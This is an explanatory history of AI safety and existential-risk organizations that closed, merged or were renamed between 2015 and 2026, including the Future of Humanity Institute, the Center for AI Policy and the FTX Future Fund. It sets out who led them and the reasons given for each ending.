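# AI safety and existential-risk organizations that closed, 2015–2026: who led them and why they ended

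## Which organizations ended, and what kinds of ending there were

Between 2015 and 2026, more than a dozen small institutes and nonprofits working on AI safety and existential risk closed, merged or turned into something else. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Much of AI safety developed in organizations like these, many of which drew staff and money from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

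Leaders of the closed organizations mostly gave one of three explanations. The first is that the host university withdrew its support. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the best known of the group, gave this explanation. Its closing statement describes "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The Global Priorities Institute, a sister institute at Oxford whose founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves, closed fifteen months later, but its farewell page gives no reason.

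Other leaders said the money ran out. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that pressed the US Congress for AI safety laws, could not get funding from its traditional donors. JJ Hepburn gave lack of funds and burnout as the two reasons for stopping AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers into the field. Nick Beckstead's team at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, resigned as the exchange collapsed.

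The remaining leaders chose to end, restructure or rename their organizations. Zach Robinson announced the break-up of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed much of the effective altruism movement. Jonas Vollmer's Foundational Research Institute and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, took a single new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk. Andreas Stuhlmüller's Ought, a nonprofit research lab, spun off its main product as a company. Christoph Winter's Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI.

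### Four kinds of ending

Only some of these endings were closures, in which the organization stopped its work altogether. For example, Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning researchers into AI safety, shut down after it failed to find a funder.

In a merger, one organization absorbs another. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, spent the year to June 2025 preparing to join the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). Its grantmaking continued after it stopped being a separate organization.

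A renaming keeps the staff and the legal body but changes the name and often the remit, so an organization can drop a purpose without announcing a closure. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the renamed body was to do much of the same work, including testing whether AI systems threaten national security. The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the announcement didn't mention loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

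The last kind of ending is a spin-out followed by dormancy, in which a parent organization's projects become separate legal entities and leave it without any projects. In November 2023, the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK charity decided to spin out all their projects and take on no new ones. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, left Effective Ventures through a spin-out and set up its own charities in the US and the UK. In the comments under Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, Robinson wrote that if the entity survived at all, he expected it to do so "in a minimalist fashion".

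In 2023, Ought spun out a single product, its AI research assistant Elicit, as a public benefit corporation, which is a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Unlike a charity, such a company can sell shares to investors.

An organization's work can stop years before it legally ceases to exist. After the last employee leaves, a charity or company still owns property, holds contracts and owes debts until its directors settle those matters and dissolve it. The orderly process of ending the work, called a wind-down, often takes longer than planned. Effective Ventures' UK charity first expected in its accounts to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", as Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* reported, but a year later the date had moved to 2026 or beyond. The charity still had a manor house to sell, and found a buyer only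 in November 2025. It also still housed a large organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which admitted in *Building sustainable momentum*, its progress report on 2025, that its departure had taken longer than planned.

Sometimes the legal entity survives because it has other projects. When Hepburn put AI Safety Support on an "indefinite pause" in July 2023, the Australian charity behind it, AI Safety Support Ltd, kept supporting several unrelated projects. Sometimes the founders want to be able to restart. Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center for AI Policy's last newsletter, that the group was "essentially closed" but that new donations might still revive it.

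Oxford's two institutes were parts of the university, not separate legal entities, so no legal entity remained to be dissolved once the staff contracts ended.

### A host, a few funders and a founder

Nearly all of these organizations were small, and most relied on the same supports. The first was a legal host. Universities hosted the academic groups, and fiscal sponsors hosted many of the others. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that gives projects a legal home, receives donations for them and is responsible for their conduct. A sponsored project doesn't need its own board, auditor or payroll, so two or three people can start work quickly. Robinson credited Effective Ventures with letting projects launch "with lower friction".

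Projects that share a host also share legal risk. If one brings on a lawsuit or a scandal, the others suffer for it, so a careful host will hold all of them to rules that suit the most cautious. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the grants that excited him most had also created the most legal risk for CEA, his host. Over time he had begun to adjust what he would consider to fit CEA's operations. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it.

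A university has more control over an organization than a sponsor does, because it employs the researchers. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the institute closed in April 2024 without the faculty having to abolish it. The hosts were also few and close together. The UK charity shared an Oxford office building, Trajan House, with both of the university's institutes.

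The organizations' money also came from a few sources. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation's trustees counted losing that donor among their main risks, though they expected ample warning. Smaller groups were less able to absorb the loss of a funder. By July 2022, AI Safety Support had received $425,000 from three funders, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. Of that, $200,000 came from the FTX Future Fund, which ended four months later.

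Legal form can shrink the list further. Most US charities are 501(c)(3) organizations, so gifts to them are tax-deductible but their lobbying is restricted. A 501(c)(4) may lobby extensively, but its donors get no deduction, which makes it harder for an advocacy group of this kind to raise money. Grantmakers that are charities also have to be careful. Parikh counted grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy among the legally complex ones.

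Another cause was dependence on the founder. A group of three or four people seldom has a second person ready to run it, and funders are often backing the founder's reputation. Hepburn said that even with full funding, he would no longer have wanted to be in charge when the next round of fundraising came. The LTFF's managers treated their own judgement as what donors had paid for, so when they decided to leave in 2026, they closed the fund instead of handing its name to strangers.

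### The smaller closures

Arkose's notice contains more evidence about the quality of its work than most. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals. They arranged 179 of the calls by writing directly to people with papers at the field's three main conferences. Arkose reported that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That figure covers only the 52% who gave feedback straight away, so about two in five of everyone called reported this benefit. Because they responded just after a friendly conversation, their feedback is decent evidence that they welcomed the calls but does little to show that the calls changed their careers.

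Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, and often got no feedback. Its staff guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off, but whether that was why they declined is unknown. Arkose had only enough cash to operate for a short time, and its staff chose to close rather than reshape the programme to suit funders whose objections they did not know.

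The Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in California for talented high-school students, gave several reasons for closing. Its founders had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), they explained that funding was unlikely to support that scale, that the programme had succeeded less than they first hoped, and that AI was advancing rapidly. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, so half of the programme's known backing came from a funder that had collapsed a year before the programme ended. Few leaders in this history admit in a closing notice that results fell short, which makes this one more credible than most.

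Alvea, a biosecurity company with both investors and donors, also wound down. In its notice, Alvea referred to the company's "ultimate dissolution". Such final wording is unusual in this field, where organizations tend to prefer pausing.

Three endings in 2026 were different because none of the people responsible said that money had run out. Parikh's fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each. He wrote that other grantmakers now covered much of the same ground, that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do, and that the legal friction at CEA had worn on him. He expected employees of AI companies to give billions of dollars. The outgoing managers kept control of about three quarters of the remaining balance, some $2.8 million, and left the rest to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin.

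EA Funds presented the new fund as distinct from the old one, with a new full-time team, and not as a renaming, although the two have the same host and much the same purpose. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* also describes them as distinct, and the organization's researchers will not carry over their favourable assessment of the old fund.

Since 2023, Giving What We Can had relied on just two bodies to direct its donors' money for reducing global catastrophes, and the other one, the Emerging Challenges Fund, was closing too. The fund was run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. More than 2,000 people had given to it since August 2022, and it had granted over $3.5 million. The *Emerging Challenges Fund* notice explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview's advantage lies with major donors. Giving What We Can approached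 eight possible evaluators, including funds that might replace the two, and found one ready for assessment.

Ozzie Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which built software for making estimates under uncertainty, went dormant when he took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt short of computing power and worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI has no full-time employees now, but Gooen remains president of its board, and it has enough committed money to keep its main tools running for at least four years. He added in the comments that fundraising had never been easy, even for the modest sums he asked for. Still, in his account and the two funds' notices, the main reason for ending was that the people in charge had limited time and could use it elsewhere.

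### The endings side by side

The reasons in the table come from the organizations' own leaders, who had a stake in how people would remember the ending. A leader who has lost a dispute with a host, or who hopes to raise money for another project, has reason to blame something outside the organization. The other party's account seldom appears alongside the leader's. The Future of Humanity Institute's statement does not include the Faculty's case, and Arkose's funders have not commented.

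Outside sources are better evidence for when organizations ended than for why. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dated the FTX Future Fund team's resignations to 10 November 2022. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* adds that the fund had launched only that February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion within the year. Both reports take the motive for the resignations from the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues.

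| Organization | Years active | Leader at the end | Kind of ending | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Institute and Effective Altruism Foundation | 2013–2020 under the institute's old name | Jonas Vollmer | Renaming, as the Center on Long-Term Risk | 2020 | One name for research on worst-case risks |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Nick Beckstead | Closure; the team resigned | 10 November 2022 | Unable to process grants; doubts about FTX's integrity |
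| AI Safety Support | 2020–2023 | JJ Hepburn | Closure; the charity survives | July 2023 | Burnout and lack of funds |
| Ought | Until 2023 | Andreas Stuhlmüller | Spin-out of Elicit | 2023 | A company could raise capital to grow Elicit |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2022–2023 | Jonas Vollmer, co-founder | Closure | November 2023 | Funding outlook, results below hopes, rapid AI progress |
| Legal Priorities Project | From 2020 under its old name | Christoph Winter | Renaming, as the Institute for Law & AI | By 2024 | Focus had narrowed to AI |
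| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005–2024 | Nick Bostrom | Closure | 16 April 2024 | Administrative obstacles in its Oxford faculty |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023–2025 | Jason Green-Lowe | Closure | 2025 | Lack of funding |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018–2025 | None named on its closing page; founding director Hilary Greaves | Closure | End of July 2025 | None given |
| Arkose | Calls from 2023 to 2025 | None named in its notice; contact "Victoria" | Closure | 2025 | Lack of funding |
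| Effective Ventures | 2012 onwards | Zach Robinson at the announcement; Rob Gledhill at the UK charity in 2025 | Spin-outs, then wind-down | Decided November 2023; UK wind-down expected in 2026 or later | Projects better served by independence |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Caleb Parikh | Closure, with a successor fund | 2026 | Better uses of managers' time; other funders; legal friction |
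| Emerging Challenges Fund | 2022–2026 | Simran Dhaliwal, Longview's chief executive | Closure | 2026 | Longview's strength is advising major donors |
| QURI | 2019–2026 | Ozzie Gooen | Dormancy | 2026 | Founder left for Google DeepMind |

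## The university withdrew support: Oxford's two institutes

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made the largest gift in Oxford's history, provided its first funding, which paid for a few people for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked.

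FHI stayed small until Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, became a bestseller. Its funding then grew quickly. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report. Sandberg, a researcher who joined in 2006 and stayed to the end, wrote that staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic.

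The Faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising ended this growth. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who try to prevent catastrophes, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says it eased occasionally after negotiation. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million.

The freeze could shrink FHI without anyone being dismissed because its researchers were on short contracts. Firing someone at Oxford is nearly impossible, so Bostrom hired researchers for two or three years at a time and extended the contracts of perhaps 30% of them. This let FHI take chances on unusual candidates while it could recruit, but under the freeze it could not replace researchers whose contracts ran out. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

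By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The Faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

In late 2023, the Faculty decided not to renew the last contracts. In March 2024, Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned from a university IT worker that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief, and he told The Guardian that he had resigned from Oxford afterwards (*Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*).

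### The case against the Faculty

The closing statement mentioned "administrative headwinds", but Bostrom used stronger language. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, he described a growing "pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy". He noted that FHI sat in a philosophy faculty, although by then most of its researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg wrote of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

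Sandberg's best-known example is a small grant that both the funder and the university had approved. FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached an account they could spend from. One administrator jokingly made this a unit of work, "the Oxford". Before the freeze, FHI already found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and it struggled to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. From 2022 it couldn't update its website.

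The most serious example involved a COVID-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but some of it would have paid outside software engineers. Getting the university to accept such a grant proved too difficult, so the larger project never happened. Kulveit told Ough that he came to worry about the same mismatch of speeds in other emergencies.

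These examples are good evidence that the Faculty was slow, but weaker evidence that anyone there meant harm. Every former staff member Ough interviewed for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) believed the freezes and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. But a faculty used to filling teaching posts one at a time would have struggled with an institute of 40 people even if it had wanted to help. Sandberg himself gives the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring as one reason so much of the big grant went unspent.

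Slowness doesn't explain a ban, though, and the pandemic might explain a hiring pause in 2020 but hardly one still in force years later. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same faculty as FHI and shared some of its funders. Its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* lists three philosophers who joined between August 2021 and January 2022. They were recruited in rounds held in autumn 2020, about when FHI's freeze began, so these hires alone are weak evidence.

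GPI's psychology team is better evidence that the Faculty's restrictions applied to FHI in particular. Eva Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* described psychology as a field the institute was still trying to expand into. A later staff list, the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*, includes a senior research fellow and a predoctoral fellow in psychology. So GPI could start work in a new discipline, outside philosophy, while FHI was shrinking.

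### FHI's own part in the breakdown

Sandberg's final report defends FHI, which makes its admissions more believable. Sandberg wrote that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He added that FHI had several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and had kept its informal early structure too long as it grew.

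Most of the offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted Outlook, and they travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there.

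Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and became its first executive director, so the problems he described from his time at Oxford began well before the freeze. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair, who declined to comment, arrived in 2018. Both accounts can be true, but together they make it hard to blame one official for everything.

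Owen Cotton-Barratt made the most detailed criticism. He ran FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, and resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he later showed Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the Faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

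The letter can't have caused the freeze, which came first, but it shows that a senior colleague who admired Bostrom and had seen the dispute from inside held him partly responsible. Other details in Ough's account fit this view. Bostrom worked mostly at night and protected his concentration so carefully that Singh, at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on the Faculty.

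FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty. It asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

### An institute that outgrew its faculty

In a third account, both sides are less to blame. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty measured success by well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI measured it by "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef full of small holes where odd fish can live, and wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

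This account fits the chronology better than the others. In its early years FHI was short of money and had to satisfy academic funders, so it behaved much like other research groups. It produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some of them on topics its researchers considered less important. Open Philanthropy's grants removed that pressure. The freeze came about two years after the £13.3 million grant. By then FHI was larger than the Faculty that housed it and no longer needed to do the kind of work the Faculty valued most.

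FHI could have left Oxford, as its AI governance team did in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. Senior staff discussed following the team out of the university, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or keeping Bostrom as head of research under a separate chief executive, but none of this happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

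### Oxford's reply

Oxford has said very little about closing FHI. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it gave no reason and repeated its earlier general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called this a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, but also gave no reason.

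Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. If his account is accurate, both sides agree that running FHI took more administration than the Faculty could provide. They disagree over whether the Faculty was obstructive or the institute was unreasonably hard to run.

### The old email

In a 1996 email to a mailing list, Bostrom, then 23, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. On 9 January 2023, after hearing that the critic Émile Torres was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him and opened an investigation. In August 2023 an Oxford representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

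Press coverage of the closure brought up the email, and Cherwell described it alongside Bostrom's complaints about the Faculty. But the email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. By the time it came out, FHI had lost much of its staff. One FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019, before the freeze, staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document, and many staff members named some kind of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze.

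The decision not to renew contracts is different, because the Faculty made it only months after Bostrom's suspension ended. The suspension itself also hurt the institute, whether or not anyone in the Faculty held the email against it. For about seven months, Bostrom could not contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. When his staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, it told them that this was a matter for the director, so the person with authority to negotiate FHI's future was not allowed to do so.

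Bostrom says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not disputed his account, which gives the denial some weight, but it isn't strong evidence because both sides had reason to prefer it. Bostrom would not want to have caused the closure of his own institute, and Oxford could not easily have closed FHI over conduct for which it had just cleared him.

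The collapse of FTX in November 2022 also came too late to explain the freeze, but it could have made the Faculty less willing to keep the institute. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most prominent donor, and FHI by then shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI since its early years, called the institute's death "overdetermined" in a eulogy at an Oxford pub, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The freeze alone would probably have been enough to close FHI, given how quickly its contracts ran out.

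The Faculty's records could settle most of this. Minutes from 2020 should show who imposed the freeze, why, and what FHI would have had to do to end it. Sandberg blames the Faculty for the freeze, while Ough attributes it to the university. Former staff recall a formal review of FHI in 2022, whose findings have not been made public. Papers from late 2023 would show whether the people deciding on the contracts discussed the email, FTX or only the cost of administration. Letters between the philosophy and physics faculties would show whether anyone blocked the transfer.

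### Where FHI's people and projects went

The Centre for the Governance of AI is FHI's clearest descendant. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set it up as a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI, and it grew into FHI's largest team. It left the university in 2021, taking its staff and work with it before FHI closed. Effective Ventures was its legal home for a time. Sandberg counts it among FHI's great successes.

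Bostrom's later institute is the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is his term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The initiative registered as a company in August 2023. Its director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at Oxford's two institutes. By April 2024, Bostrom was listed on his website as the initiative's principal researcher. The initiative registered before the Faculty's decision on the last contracts, which suggests that people close to Bostrom were already preparing to work outside Oxford.

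Other researchers moved to organizations that have no legal connection with FHI. According to Ough, Ord and his former assistant Fin Moorhouse were at Forethought as of 2025. Forethought is an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, works there too. Sandberg went to the Mimir Centre for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he wrote that he hoped it could become something like FHI for northern Europe. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first specialists in AI safety, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI.

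Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. None of FHI's staff moved to it. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab as a replacement. If he is right, the Faculty objected more to how FHI worked, or to its size, than to the questions it studied.

### The Global Priorities Institute

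GPI studied how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and, later, psychology. Hilary Greaves directed it from 2017, when it was still being set up, until 2022. An acting director then ran it until Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over in 2023. She planned to add more empirical research and build a wider network of economists at other universities.

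Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, was to be acting director. It is less clear who was in charge when the institute closed. The late staff list on the Global Priorities Institute's website has no director. The only two people in its leadership team are Bales, as assistant director for philosophy, and Andreas Mogensen, as director for external academic engagement. Bales is the most likely to have been in charge, since he had already been named acting director.

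The Global Priorities Institute's closing notice gives no reason, and none of these directors appears to have explained the closure in public. The evidence that GPI closed for the same reason as FHI is poor, even though the two institutes shared a faculty and closed so close together. GPI kept recruiting while FHI could not, and its leaders have made no public complaint about the Faculty. Its work was also closer to what philosophers usually publish. In 2025 Ough still cited GPI as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and he called it "more academically legible" than FHI.

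Lack of money is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is also thin. When she was leaving, Vivalt acknowledged that funding had become harder to get, but she was answering questions about changes to GPI's programmes. She said GPI ran one of its fellowships less often mainly because it took up too much of the researchers' time, not because of its cost. She also argued that most research of this kind now happened at other universities, which she took as a sign that the field had matured. That might have made it easier to close the institute, but nobody at GPI has given it as the reason.

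## The money ran out: the FTX Future Fund, AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy

Lack of money is a much better documented cause of closure at the FTX Future Fund, which lasted from February to November 2022. Nick Beckstead ran it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked on his team, and William MacAskill advised them. The fund could make grants only while the businesses of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded them.

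All five, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the resignation letter of 10 November. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses behind the fund. The fund would have closed for lack of money whatever the team thought of FTX, but their doubts explain why they left together on the same day, before they knew exactly what had gone wrong. They condemned any dishonesty by FTX's leaders without asserting that there had been any. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

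The Future Fund team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had committed to. They gave no figure and could only offer to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity. FTX's collapse also affected Effective Ventures, whose charities had taken FTX money.

In the comments under the letter, readers argued over whether the team should have seen trouble coming. Kerry Vaughan wrote that many of the early staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left together years earlier over his leadership, and that some members of the Future Fund knew of their complaints. Vaughan didn't name his sources for what the fund's members knew, and he did not claim that any of them knew about fraud. Two people who had left Alameda at that time replied. One thought Vaughan's summary was inaccurate, and the other remembered Bankman-Fried flagrantly disregarding legal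 safeguards.

### AI Safety Support and the donor who waited

JJ Hepburn's AI Safety Support published a newsletter, offered free health coaching and ran an online chat group for alignment researchers. When he announced its "indefinite pause" in July 2023, the work had already been on hold for some time. He wrote that he was not looking for offers of funding.

The two causes Hepburn later named in a comment, burnout and lack of funds, were connected. He had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and AI Safety Support ran out of money while he waited for a decision. A few weeks before the announcement, he was also talking to a private donor who could have funded a full year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money, so the delay must mean it had some concern about AI Safety Support.

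A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed because it was short of money. He reasoned that the delay was, if anything, a good sign, since the fund would already have rejected an application that fell below its normal standard. If he had known this earlier, he could have told the donor, who might have helped both organizations.

The LTFF's scoring system makes his reasoning plausible. Its managers scored applications from -5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, usually between 2.0 and 2.5, though they once raised it to 2.9. An application averaging 2.7 would have passed under the usual threshold but failed under the higher one, so managers who expected more donations had a reason to delay a decision on it. However, AI Safety Support's score is not public, and some of the delay may have occurred because most of the fund's managers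 worked on it part-time.

One commenter believed the organization closed only because it lacked funding, and pointed out that people who don't get paid tend to quit. Hepburn's account partly supports this, since waiting for money was part of what exhausted him. By the time he understood the delay, a grant could no longer have solved the problem. Hepburn moved on to a new organization, Ashgro.

### The Center for AI Policy

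The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety laws, launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch announcement listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Its website also credits seed funding from an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype.

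The center made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon after. Larsen left in spring 2024. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that the center could succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe took over as executive director. He had been a product-safety litigator and a data scientist but had never formally led an organization. He remained responsible for the center's draft legislation and, until October 2024, wrote all its funding applications.

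The founders first proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and shut down development in an emergency. The center published a full bill in April 2024. A year later it issued a version meant to appeal more to Republicans, the Responsible AI Act, which gave more of the work to private auditors. According to Green-Lowe, its main provisions were:

- Private auditors would have to examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate.
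- The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were.
- Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report it.
- Groups that suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.
- The government could act at once against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The bill did not include a ban or pause on developing superintelligence. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff gave him blank stares when he raised that idea but invited him back when he talked about mandatory audits.

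By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, although none of those bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at the center, wrote after it closed that "we don't really know" whether its work had an impact. He and Green-Lowe both thought the center would be most valuable if a disaster made Congress want to act, because it would already have a bill and know congressional staff. This is a reasonable strategy for an advocacy group, but it gave funders little to measure when they decided whether to renew their support.

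### One month of cash

In May 2025, Green-Lowe published the center's finances and asked the public for help. Keeping its ten-person team would cost at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. The center had about $150,000, enough for roughly five weeks. It needed some of that for unused leave and an orderly shutdown, so without new money he would have to lay everyone off at the end of the month.

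More than 90% of the budget went to staff, and Green-Lowe saw no good way to cut it. The center had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress, and they relied on colleagues for policy advice, press work and grassroots organizing. When the center had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked whom it represented, and its staff had no convincing answer.

He named five possible sources of money, but most would pay too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would not announce its grants until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, would probably not pay out until September or October. Staying open through the summer would have cost another $400,000. Even if all five had given nearly as much as he could hope for, the money would barely have covered the year.

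A year earlier, raising money had been easier than hiring. Several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he spent 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising that person's salary. The team reached ten people in January 2025, and its funding fell by more than half that year. He denied that this was a planning failure, arguing that the team had looked small for the money available in 2024. But the center had no guaranteed income, and its donors could quickly lose interest.

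The appeal failed, and the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work. It kept two small services: a network of young advocates and free expert advice on draft legislation. It also kept its 501(c)(4) status, and Green-Lowe remained its executive director.

### Why funders declined

Green-Lowe named eight organizations and individuals that had turned the center down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the LTFF. He believed the center's reputation among funders had "quietly plummeted" and that they were wrong to think less of it. In his seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the field had three researchers for every advocate when it needed the opposite. He partly blamed the funders' staff, most of whom came from research.

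To support this, he used public profiles to count the backgrounds of AI grantmakers at five large funders. He gave full weight to one person with clear experience of political advocacy, half weight to five borderline cases, and 15% to ten people with minor experience. This gave a total of about 5 advocacy experts, compared with 19 researchers on a similar count. He chose the weights himself, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain with different ones. The count doesn't show that the imbalance caused the rejections, because a funder convinced that research matters most would both hire researchers and fund research.

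Williams shared some of these complaints but put more of the blame on the center. Several people told him that its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which left employees in unsuitable roles and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. Williams started writing believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but people who knew the funding world persuaded him that the center's own failings had mattered more than he had thought. He is more credible on this than Green-Lowe because he changed his mind against his former employer's interest and had not been responsible for its hiring.

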